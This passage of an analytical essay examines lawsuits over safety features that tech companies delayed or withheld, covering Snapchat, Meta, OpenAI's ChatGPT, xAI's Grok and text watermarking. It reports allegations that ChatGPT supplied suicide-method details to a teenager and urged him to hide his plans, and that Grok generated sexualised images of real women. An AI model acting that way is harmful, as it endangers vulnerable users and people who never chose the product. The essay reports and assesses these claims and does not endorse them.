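The ruling did not settle Apple's moral responsibility. Wilhelm was much more to blame than Apple, but the Modisettes never chose his phone and could not control how he used it. Apple could have reduced the danger to people like them while drivers remained responsible for their own conduct. Its 2017 feature would probably not have saved Moriah, because it silences notifications only for users who turn it on, and a driver willing to make a video call at highway speed could leave it off.

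### Snapchat's Speed Filter

In May 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at about 113 miles an hour and hit a tree. Minutes earlier, one of them had used Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displays the user's speed on a photo or video. Snapchat gave users trophies and other rewards without telling them how to earn them. According to the parents of two of the men, many users suspected or believed that recording a speed of 100 miles an hour would earn a reward.

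The parents alleged that Snap, which runs the app, should have known this from news articles, an online petition, at least three earlier accidents and another lawsuit. Snap had warned people not to use the filter while driving, but the parents said the warnings did not work and Snap should have restricted the app at dangerous speeds.

A trial judge dismissed the parents' claim against Snap under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (Wardlaw, 2021), a federal appeals court reversed that decision. The parents were complaining about a filter and a reward system that Snap had designed, not about anyone's post, and Snap could have made both features safer without altering any user's content. Wardlaw added that the parents could not blame Snap for showing the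 men their friends' videos of speeding, because that would be a complaint about publishing.

The ruling settled only immunity, and Wardlaw declined to decide whether the parents had properly alleged that the filter caused the crash. Still, their case on causation looks stronger than the Modisettes', because they alleged that Snap gave young drivers a reason to speed. The remedy was also simpler, since Snap could remove the filter without inventing anything. A company that learns its own feature encourages people to take a deadly risk should need very little time to switch it off.

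The distinction between enabling a danger and encouraging it is harder to apply when a company designs a whole product to hold people's attention. The Modisettes argued that smartphones are compulsive, and Apple let the court assume that they are addictive. This did not help the family's case, partly because they had not alleged that the iPhone was more addictive to drivers than other phones. Addictive design is the main complaint in the lawsuits against Meta.

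### Meta's late defaults

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gets nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it generally earns more when people use its apps more. Its critics say this is why it was late to add several safeguards for teenagers. Some of their evidence came out in court, but some consists of lawyers' descriptions of internal documents.

| Safeguard | Earlier step | Later step | Reason given for the wait | Basis for that reason |
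|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring explicit images in messages | Discussed in 2018 | Launched in April 2024 | Privacy of messages | Meta's explanation |
| Private accounts | Considered in 2019 | Default in September 2024 | Loss of engagement and users | Allegation in a brief |
| Hiding "like" counts | Tested in January 2020 | Agreed in August 2026 | Loss of 1 percent of advertising revenue | Allegation by the states |
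| "Take a Break" prompts | Optional from 2021 | Default in late 2024 | Loss of time spent on the app | Testimony at trial |

#### Private accounts and likes

When an account is private, strangers cannot see what its owner posts. *Senators ask Meta why it waited so long*, from Senator Brian Schatz's office, cites a court filing which alleges that in 2019 Meta considered making every teenager's account private but rejected the plan after finding that it would "likely smash engagement". Schatz and four other senators from both parties asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to explain the delay.

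The allegations come from *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for school districts suing Meta and other companies. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, gives a more specific estimate in its summary of the brief, *Meta's Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025). By 2020, Meta's growth team had allegedly calculated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenage users a year with the private default.

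If that estimate is genuine, Meta had a strong commercial reason to wait. But it covers only what the company would lose, and a reasonable decision also required an estimate of how many teenagers the default would protect from unwanted contact. According to the same summary, a 2022 audit allegedly found that Instagram had recommended 1.4 million potentially inappropriate adults to teenage users in a single day. Most of those recommendations may have led to no harm, but a number that large should have made Meta reconsider its 2019 decision.

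Meta tested hiding like counts after research linked getting fewer likes to worse mental health in some teenagers, particularly girls. According to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*, the states allege that Meta expected hidden counts to reduce advertising revenue by 1 percent and then declined to make them the default. Meta has long said the test's results were inconclusive. Inconclusive results would have been a good reason to run a better test, but they cannot explain six years of waiting unless Meta kept investigating.

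#### Take a Break

The evidence about Take a Break is firmer. Instagram introduced this feature in 2021 to suggest that young users pause after a certain time on the app, but they had to turn it on themselves. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) describes an internal document, admitted in evidence, which showed that only 1.8 percent of teenagers were using the feature at one point. George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's well-being team, gave a figure of 0.165 percent. The two figures may refer to different dates or groups, but both show that very few people used the feature.

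Around the time of the launch, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wrote in a blog post that "more than 90%" of people who used the feature kept it on. If 18 of every 1,000 teenagers turned it on and 90 percent of them kept it on, about 16 in 1,000 still had it on. A parent who read only the published figure might well have thought that most teenagers were taking breaks.

Volichenko's team wanted the prompts to be on by default for younger teenagers, because people are far more likely to use a feature if it is already on. Managers refused. Volichenko explained that "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*). Core metrics are Meta's measures of how long and how often people use its products.

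A prompt to take a break works only if people spend less time on the app, so a manager at Meta who rejected every loss of use would reject any version that worked. By contrast, the scooter company's speed cap prevents falls, and the 8 percent drop in trips is an unfortunate side effect. Some of the time lost to a break prompt was valuable to the teenagers, who may have been talking to friends, but Meta could not tell from its measures whether a teenager had enjoyed an hour on the app or had been trying to avoid it.

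### Meta's answers

Mosseri did not dispute the 1.8 percent figure in court. He said that the prompts had helped less than Instagram had hoped and that he wished the company had fixed the feature sooner. But he called the early figures "entirely moot" because the prompts had become the default for teenagers in late 2024. That change did not protect a 14-year-old using Instagram in 2022. The states' lawyer pointed out that Meta changed the default only after the states sued it in 2023.

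Mosseri also complained that the lawyer was concentrating on one feature out of many. He said there were "no silver bullets", and Instagram had introduced other features in the meantime, including Quiet Mode, which silences notifications. This reasonably answers the charge that Meta did nothing, and a company cannot build every possible safeguard at once. It does not explain why Meta left Take a Break optional, since the feature already existed and Volichenko's team was asking only to change the default setting.

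Meta defends its slowness to act on explicit images partly by saying that it had to balance safety against the privacy of people's messages. The two do conflict if Meta has to read messages on its own computers to find the images. They conflict much less if software on the teenager's phone blurs an image without reporting it to anyone, so the strength of this defence depends on when Meta could have built such software.

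Mosseri also objected that reporters and lawyers take "small bits from much larger documents". The objection is fair for the phrase "likely smash engagement", which most people have seen only in an excerpt chosen by Meta's opponents. The full document may contain good arguments against private accounts. The objection is weaker for Take a Break, because Meta was selective too. It published the 90 percent figure but, as Mosseri confirmed, never disclosed how few teenagers used the feature.

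The states' lawyer also produced messages in which Instagram employees discussed a presentation for Mosseri about harmful content. Meta's lawyers had advised them to restrict the data he would see in order to limit his "litigation exposure". Mosseri said he had not known about this exchange. If the employees followed such advice, Mosseri, who had the power to change defaults, would have known less about why they needed changing. A court might call that wilful blindness if he had asked for the data to be restricted, but there is no evidence that he did.

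### Nominal deployment

Take a Break is an example of what could be called nominal deployment, in which a company offers a fix as an option that hardly anyone uses. The company can truthfully say the fix is available, even though most of its customers are no safer than before.

Suppose the scooter company had released the speed cap in March as an option in its app, and 1.8 percent of riders had turned it on. If those riders were typical, the cap would have prevented about nine falls over the next year, compared with 480 if every scooter had it. The cautious riders who look for such an option might be the least likely to fall, which would make the benefit even smaller. Releasing the cap this way would have been nearly as harmful as withholding it. General Motors did much the same when it offered its key insert only to customers who complained.

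Making a safety feature opt-in is sometimes right when the feature helps a few people and annoys the rest, and it can be a cautious first step while a company is unsure whether the feature works. Respect for adults' choices is a weaker reason, because adults can turn off a feature that is on by default, as riders could with the speed cap. Respect for choice is an even weaker reason when the user is 13, since a parent can decide whether to turn the feature off.

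It was reasonable for Meta to launch Take a Break as an option in 2021 and see how teenagers reacted. Once it knew that almost none of them had turned the feature on, it could no longer treat it as a serious response to overuse. By 2023 at the latest, Meta's own staff had proposed the obvious remedy, and from then on, keeping the feature optional was much like withholding a finished fix.

Low uptake also affects causation. A social media company might argue that an injured teenager would never have turned on an optional safeguard, just as the steel worker's employers argued that he would not have worn a safety belt. That argument works against a complaint that the company failed to offer the option, but not against a complaint that the safeguard should have been on by default, because low uptake shows why the option was inadequate.

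A safety feature that is on by default can still have little effect if users dismiss its prompt with one tap and keep scrolling. Meta therefore needs to know whether Take a Break changes how long teenagers stay on the app, which it can't learn from the number of accounts that have the feature switched on.

### What the juries decided

New Mexico sued Meta under the state's consumer-protection law, and its case was the first of the recent cases against the company to reach a verdict. On 24 March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million over harms to young users, according to Axios' *Meta and YouTube found negligent in landmark social media addiction trial*.

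The next day, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable to a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at about nine, and said addiction to them had led to depression, anxiety and a distorted view of her body. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages.

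The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube contained seven questions, and the jury answered yes to all of them:

1. Was YouTube negligent in the design or operation of its service?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?
3. Did YouTube know, or should it have known, that the service was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way?
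4. Should it have known that users would not realise the danger?
5. Did it fail to warn of the danger adequately?
6. Would a reasonable company have given a warning or instructions?
7. Was the lack of a warning a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

To answer these questions, jurors did not have to decide whether YouTube should have introduced a safeguard sooner. A jury could treat a long delay as evidence of negligent design or operation, because it may show that a safer design was available and that managers knew about it. But jurors could also have answered yes if they thought YouTube had designed its service carelessly and never thought of a fix.

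Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She held that Section 230 did not bar the claims, according to Mealey's *Challenges To $6M Verdict Rejected In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Meta and YouTube both filed notices of appeal in July. The companies may try to use the Gilead ruling, which came a few weeks later, but it should not help them much. K.G.M. did not accept that the apps were safe enough, and Groban left negligent design claims unchanged.

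### The states' trial and settlement

The federal trial in which Mosseri and Volichenko testified began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in 2023, and California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first to go to trial. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the states' claims as deception, unfair practices and breaches of a federal children's privacy law. Delay was not the legal basis of the case, although much of the testimony was about late safeguards.

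Because of Section 230, the judge had limited the unfairness claims to features that alter people's appearance, features that restrict time on the apps, and Instagram's support for multiple accounts. That list covered Take a Break but not the decision about private accounts. The states used Take a Break mainly to show deception, arguing that Meta had kept parents from learning how little it was doing. This approach had a large advantage over a complaint about delay because the states did not have to prove that Meta was obliged to introduce the prompts by any particular date.

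The parties settled these claims on 26 August, so no jury decided them. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years and continued to deny the allegations. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the agreement the same day, after pressing the lawyers on its details. The agreement covers 51 attorneys general, and Texas made a separate deal for about $1 billion. Thousands of other cases against social media companies continue.

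The payment is large, but Meta can afford it. Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Meta earned a profit of about $16 billion in its most recent quarter, and quotes Engstrom, the law professor, calling the sum "hardly a body blow". A company that compares such a payment with years of extra advertising income might still conclude that delay was profitable.

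The changes to the apps may matter more, because many of them are defaults. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6 am, both of which only a parent can lift. Meta must also stop showing like counts to teenagers and submit to an independent auditor. Bonta said Meta would make the changes within months, which suggests that engineering was not the main reason for the earlier delays. Meta could have started with teenagers who gave their real age, even if checking users' ages was harder in 2019.

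Meta says the new limits will succeed only if its competitors adopt them too. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) quotes the company's argument that teenagers "move fluidly across dozens of apps". Under the settlement, if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar terms, Meta's daily limit falls from two hours to one and its payments rise. If they don't, Platformer reports, the two-hour limit will last five years instead of ten.

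The argument is fairly good for time limits, because a teenager who has used up two hours on Instagram can open TikTok. It is weak for private accounts, which keep strangers away from a teenager on Instagram whatever TikTok does. It also doesn't excuse Meta's silence about how few teenagers used Take a Break, since Meta could have published that figure without its rivals' help.

The settlement requires Meta to offer teenagers a feed that no algorithm has personalised, but only as an option, which could repeat the problem with Take a Break. If as few teenagers choose it as turned on the original prompts, it will make almost no difference to how most of them use the apps. The auditor should at least be able to find out how many choose it.

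## Lawsuits over chatbot safeguards that came late

Meta's safeguards mostly limited how long teenagers used an app and who could reach them there. A chatbot itself writes to users, so its safeguards may have to stop it from writing something dangerous or bring in a person who can help. Dozens of people are suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, over safeguards they say the company could have had in place. They usually allege that ChatGPT was defective when they or their relatives used it, citing the missing safeguard as the reasonable alternative design, and rarely sue over the delay itself.

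### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The details that follow are allegations from the *First Amended Complaint* by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC.

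OpenAI's moderation software scores messages for signs of self-harm and other dangers. The Raines say it flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December to over 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16. In his last three weeks he told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts, and the family says no safeguard ended a conversation or alerted anyone.

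How much these figures prove depends on when OpenAI had them. If its software recorded the scores as Adam typed, as the Raines allege, the company had a warning about one identifiable child. If the lawyers obtained some scores later by running his messages through the same software, those scores show only what OpenAI could have known. The Raines also say that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" the warning signs, which suggests that OpenAI never analyzed Adam's conversations this way.

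The family cites OpenAI's figure that the software detects self-harm content with up to 99.8 percent accuracy. Accuracy is a poor measure for detecting something rare. If one message in a thousand concerned self-harm, software that never flagged anything would be right 99.9 percent of the time. The family says the last photograph Adam uploaded, a few hours before his mother found him, scored 0 percent for self-harm risk. That failure supports their argument that the product was unsafe, but weakens the argument that OpenAI had a reliable way to detect self-harm risk and ignored it.

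### Which safeguards did OpenAI have?

The Raines say OpenAI could have ended dangerous conversations, because it already used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted text. But their examples only show ChatGPT refusing requests. It declined to supply the full text of a book, and when it declined to draw a public figure, it offered to help with something else. So OpenAI could make ChatGPT refuse a type of request, but it may not have had a tested way to end a conversation. Refusals could still have mattered a great deal, since the family alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam detailed information about suicide methods.

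They also say OpenAI removed a safeguard. From July 2022, its guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content with an answer such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before launching its GPT-4o model, OpenAI replaced the guidelines with a document called the Model Spec. ChatGPT was now supposed to offer support and crisis resources to people who brought up mental health, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it instead in a section about taking extra care in risky situations.

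If the Raines are right about this, OpenAI removed a safeguard, which is worse than delaying one. McMahan's test would count that as doing harm, just as it would if the scooter company installed the speed cap and then removed it with a second update. But the old rule may have been narrower than the family claims. It covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, and a teenager who writes that life feels meaningless is not asking for any of those. A flat refusal could also leave a desperate person feeling more alone, so OpenAI may have changed the rule partly for safety. The family says OpenAI wanted to keep people talking. Internal documents from the spring of 2024 could settle why the company changed the rule.

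The Raines may do better by arguing that ChatGPT broke even the new rules, which barred it from encouraging or enabling self-harm. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The family infers from a later OpenAI report that the company had originally tested GPT-4o with one harmful question at a time. The model scored 100 percent on requests for self-harm instructions in those tests, but 73.5 percent in tests with longer exchanges. The Raines also allege that Altman cut months of planned safety testing to a week so that GPT-4o would launch a day before a Google event.

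That would be good evidence of constructive knowledge. People ordinarily have long exchanges with chatbots, so a careful company would have tested such exchanges before launch. OpenAI later published an update on its mental health work that describes new tests simulating extended conversations on the subject.

#### Parental controls

According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the family wants OpenAI to verify users' ages, give parents control over children's accounts and automatically end conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm. If ChatGPT had already recorded Adam's age, an age check would have told OpenAI little. Parental controls might have helped more, but OpenAI announced them only after the family sued.

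The announcement came about a week later. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it was already working on how its models respond to distress. If so, the lawsuit did not prompt all of the work, but the family will want to know when it began and whether any of it was ready by April. OpenAI released the controls within weeks of the announcement, so they were probably not very hard to build.

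The Raines call the parental controls superficial because parents have to find them and turn them on. Instagram's Take a Break has the same problem. A parent does have to act to link their account to a child's, but OpenAI could have set stricter defaults for any user it believed to be under 18 without waiting for a parent.

California courts admit evidence of later fixes in strict liability cases, so a jury may hear about these controls when it considers whether GPT-4o was defective. The judge would ordinarily exclude the same evidence if it were offered to prove negligence.

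### Matching the allegations to the law

| Allegation | Legal element | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed teenagers would foreseeably rely on ChatGPT | Duty of care | Reports of such use that OpenAI had before April 2025 | Records showing that such use was rare and unexpected |
| OpenAI dropped a protective rule and rushed its tests | Breach | Memos that put the launch date or engagement first | Clinical advice in favour of the new rule |
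| ChatGPT had no rule for stopping dangerous conversations | Design defect | A working version that made dangerous answers rarer | Tests showing that cutting people off puts them at greater risk |
| OpenAI did not disclose that its safeguards weaken over time | Warning defect | Test results from before Adam's death | Proof that OpenAI discovered the problem afterwards |
| A safeguard would have saved Adam | Causation | Chat logs and his parents' testimony | Evidence that he would have continued elsewhere |

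Causation depends on which safeguard was delayed. If ChatGPT had ended a conversation, Adam could have started another or used a rival chatbot. An alert to his parents would probably have helped more, because he lived with them and they could have acted at any time in the three weeks after the first attempt he described.

The family alleges that in late March, Adam told ChatGPT he wanted someone to find out what he was planning and stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden. If a jury believes that this reply dissuaded him from letting someone find out, the family can argue that the product helped to prevent a rescue, as well as failing to start one.

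McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a suit over the suicide of Zane Shamblin, who was 23. Parental controls would not have helped him, so his family's case has to rely on a safeguard that also protects adults.

### OpenAI's defence

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, according to OpenAI, he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

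Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant because his family must show that he would probably have lived if OpenAI had acted differently. They do not decide the matter, since a death can have several causes and people with such thoughts are the users these safeguards should protect. If Adam did reach out to others without getting help, a jury might doubt that an alert would have saved him, although an explicit warning from OpenAI would have been harder to miss than a teenager's hint.

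The 100 referrals give OpenAI only a limited defense. They show that ChatGPT often gave the right advice, and a jury may think that no product can force a person to take it. But they also show that the software repeatedly detected the danger, and advice to call a helpline is worth much less if the next reply contains information about methods.

OpenAI also blames misuse. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the company pointed to terms of use that prohibit asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm, and to a clause telling users not to rely on its output as their only source of information. This is a weak defence to a design claim if the misuse was foreseeable. The Raines quote Altman's later estimate that about 1,500 people a week may have discussed suicide with ChatGPT and still died by suicide. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused any of these deaths, but OpenAI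 can hardly claim after making it that such conversations are unexpected.

OpenAI could also use the argument that worked for Apple against the Modisettes, that a phone merely made a driver's video call possible, but it fits the Raines' case poorly. The Modisettes lost partly because Apple had done nothing to encourage the driver, whereas the Raines allege pages of encouragement from ChatGPT.

### Why the Gilead ruling does not bar the suit

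Unlike Gilead's patients, the Raines allege that the product was defective, and the California Supreme Court's Gilead ruling left such claims intact. The missing safeguards are evidence of whether the product Adam used was defective, so the family does not need a court to recognise a new duty to act quickly. The ruling would become a serious obstacle only if a jury found GPT-4o safe enough and the family then argued that OpenAI should still have improved it sooner.

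### Is a chatbot a product, and is its output speech?

The best-known ruling on both questions came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations.

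The distinction between design and expression suits lawsuits over missing safeguards. An age check or an alert to a parent is plainly part of an app's design. A complaint that ChatGPT wrote a particular harmful sentence is harder to classify, because the sentence is both an expression and the result of how OpenAI trained the model. The EU has avoided some of this uncertainty by including software in its new product liability directive.

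Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred the suit. Conway was not prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision, and it does not bind the California judges handling *Raine*. Even if those judges decide that ChatGPT's replies are speech, a requirement to alert a parent does not restrict what the chatbot may write. Section 230 is also a poor fit for these cases because ChatGPT generates its own replies.

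### Tumbler Ridge

The next group of cases concerns OpenAI's decision not to call the police. In June 2025, the company flagged the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, whose conversations contained graphic descriptions of mass violence. Some employees recommended telling the police. After a debate, OpenAI's leaders decided to close the account instead, and the teenager opened another. In February 2026, the teenager, by then 18, killed eight people at home and at a school and wounded 27 more.

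Families of the victims of a mass shooting in Canada filed seven suits against OpenAI in April, and survivors filed more at the start of September. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) counts 30 suits in the September group, while *OpenAI PR team overrode safety concerns before Canada mass shooting, suits allege* (Miller, 2026) counts 20. The survivors allege that OpenAI's public relations staff overrode its safety team to hide the risks of ChatGPT, and that the company gave the killer "substantial assistance and encouragement".

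OpenAI could have made the call without inventing or testing anything, so engineering work does not excuse its failure to do so. The legal difficulty is the common-law rule on rescue, since most of the victims had no dealings with OpenAI. The nearest exception is the California Supreme Court's 1976 *Tarasoff* decision, which requires psychotherapists to take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge threats, whereas OpenAI had only text, though its employees had allegedly read it and reached a view.

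That distinguishes the case from a suit over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argued it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. The claim that it could not have known would be much weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

#### Reasons not to report

Reporting more users would do harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 million people use a chatbot and 50 of them are planning an attack. Software that flags all 50 and one in 10,000 of the other users would flag about 50,000 innocent people, or 1,000 for each attacker. Many would be writing fiction or describing thoughts that frighten them. A visit from armed officers can itself be dangerous, and people who expect one may stop telling anyone about their thoughts. Users also reasonably expect some privacy in conversations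 that feel like writing in a diary.

These are strong objections to automatic reports, but human review weakens them. If reviewers correctly dismiss 99 percent of the false alarms, 500 remain, or ten for each attacker, which the police could probably investigate. Reviewers had reportedly not dismissed the Tumbler Ridge account. A jury would still need to know how many other accounts OpenAI's staff had recommended reporting and how many of those users turned out to be harmless.

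OpenAI has said the account did not meet its threshold for a report to the police, which required a credible and imminent risk. A high threshold is defensible, but closing the account was a poor substitute for a report. It protected nobody once the teenager had a new account, and it may have made later warning signs harder to connect with earlier ones. To prove causation, the plaintiffs must also show that the police would have had grounds to act and would have prevented a shooting eight months later.

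In a California stalking case, OpenAI allegedly withdrew a safeguard it had already applied, by reopening an account it had closed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports an anonymous woman's claim that OpenAI had flagged her stalker for activity related to mass-casualty weapons, and that a human team restored his account the next day. She says she also reported him to the company, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict him.

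OpenAI suspended the man's account on 8 April 2026, the day before she sued. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, a San Francisco judge soon ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs. So a court can sometimes impose a safeguard quickly, at least when the danger comes from one known person and the remedy is simple.

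### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, X users told Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly. On 9 January X limited the image feature to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

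Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York that month. She alleges that Grok kept producing sexualised images of her after she objected. Other women have filed a proposed class action in California.

Causation should be easier to prove here than in *Raine*, because a filter that blocked the request would have prevented the image. The victims also have a stronger moral complaint than most users do, because they didn't choose the product and got nothing from it. xAI can blame the users who typed the requests, and it may invoke Section 230 because those users supplied the photographs, but its own software made the new images.

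The restriction to subscribers was hardly a safety fix, since anyone who paid could still use the feature. The second restriction came within about two weeks of the public outcry, which is quick compared with the other companies discussed here. That speed suggests xAI could have had a filter when it launched the feature. People had been using other software to undress women in photographs for years, so xAI should have foreseen the requests. Its worst mistake was probably launching without the filter.

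### Where the cases stand

By 4 September 2026, OpenAI was facing more than 50 lawsuits over harm to users and others, according to Harrison Dupré. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more filed on 13 and 14 October, bringing the total above 60. Five of these are private suits, one of which concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced his case with two others. Eight state attorneys general filed the rest, and Florida had already sued in June.

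In February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated *Raine* and 11 other cases in a single proceeding. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that the judge paused all 12 until the court assigned a trial judge. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats the order as a sign that AI cases have grown from individual complaints into large-scale product litigation. The number of cases has grown, but the order did not decide whether any claim was sound.

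A federal case over a man who killed his mother and himself is proceeding separately. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it in favour of the state cases. His ruling addressed only which court should hear the claims. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the San Francisco families did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

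The state attorneys general have chosen the easier route of alleging deception, much as they did against Meta. Their main claim is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They cite safeguards that users can easily get around, and say OpenAI allegedly broke a promise to devote more computing power to safety research.

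## AI safety measures that exist but are not in general use

The speed cap is easy to recognise as a fix because the scooter company had finished it and counted the falls with and without it. Measures that protect a whole AI model are harder to judge. Each one stops only part of the harm and causes some problems. Those limits alone don't rule a measure out as a fix, since the speed cap prevented only about 40 percent of downhill falls and reduced trips by 8 percent.

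The bigger difficulty is measuring how well the safeguards work. People who want to misuse a model look for weaknesses in its safeguards, so a good test result may not last. The worst harms, such as biological attacks, are also too rare to measure by comparing users who have a safeguard with users who don't. Developers instead use indirect measures, such as how many test questions about dangerous viruses a model can answer.

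A measure can reasonably count as a known fix once someone has tested it on a model like the one a developer sells and shown roughly how much it improves measured safety and what it costs. Watermarks, filtered training data and request screening come close enough to this standard that a developer who doesn't use them should have a reason.

### Watermarking text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Often several tokens would do equally well, and a random number decides which one appears. A watermark makes that choice depend partly on a secret key and the preceding words. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) gives a simplified example from Li Xiang, who helped to develop OpenAI's current method. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". With half of the possible keys, "warm" gets a 70 percent chance, and with the other half it gets 30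 percent. Readers notice nothing, because the two words remain equally common across all the keys. But anyone who holds the key can check whether a text favors the words that the key makes more likely, and these small biases add up over several hundred words.

*How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), by Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains that the watermark is weaker in factual passages and computer code because there is little room to vary the wording where only one word is right.

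#### OpenAI's unreleased tool

In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a watermarking tool for ChatGPT but had not released it. SiliconANGLE (2024) relayed that the tool had existed for almost two years, while The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* put its age at about a year. Both may be right if OpenAI had a prototype in 2022 and a finished system in 2023. Morales, in Tom's Hardware, reported the tool's stated accuracy as 99.9 percent.

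A survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found that people worldwide favoured a detection tool by four to one, according to the Journal, as quoted by Willison (2024). But some users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark, and The Verge noted that releasing the tool could hurt OpenAI's income.

In public, OpenAI gave reasons other than losing users. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the company called the tool highly accurate but said that people acting in bad faith could easily remove the watermark. It feared that watermarking would stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid, and noted that even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them across a large volume of text. It had also given priority to images and audio, which it considered riskier.

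The watermark is easy to remove, which is a good reason not to treat it as proof but a weak reason to withhold it, since many students who hand in a chatbot's essay would not try to disguise it. False alarms are a more serious concern. If a university checks 20,000 essays that students wrote themselves, a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent would lead to 200 false accusations. But schools were already using software that estimates from style whether a chatbot wrote a text, so withholding the watermark did not spare students from false accusations.

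The concern for non-native speakers applies even when the detector correctly identifies ChatGPT's text. A student who wrote an essay and asked ChatGPT to improve the English could look the same as one who wrote nothing. OpenAI could have reduced this problem by controlling who used the detector and for what.

#### What changed in 2026

Google DeepMind added a watermark called SynthID-Text to some of the Gemini chatbot's answers and found no statistically significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers. It published the method in 2024. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has since built SynthID into Gemini's regular service and released the text version for others to use.

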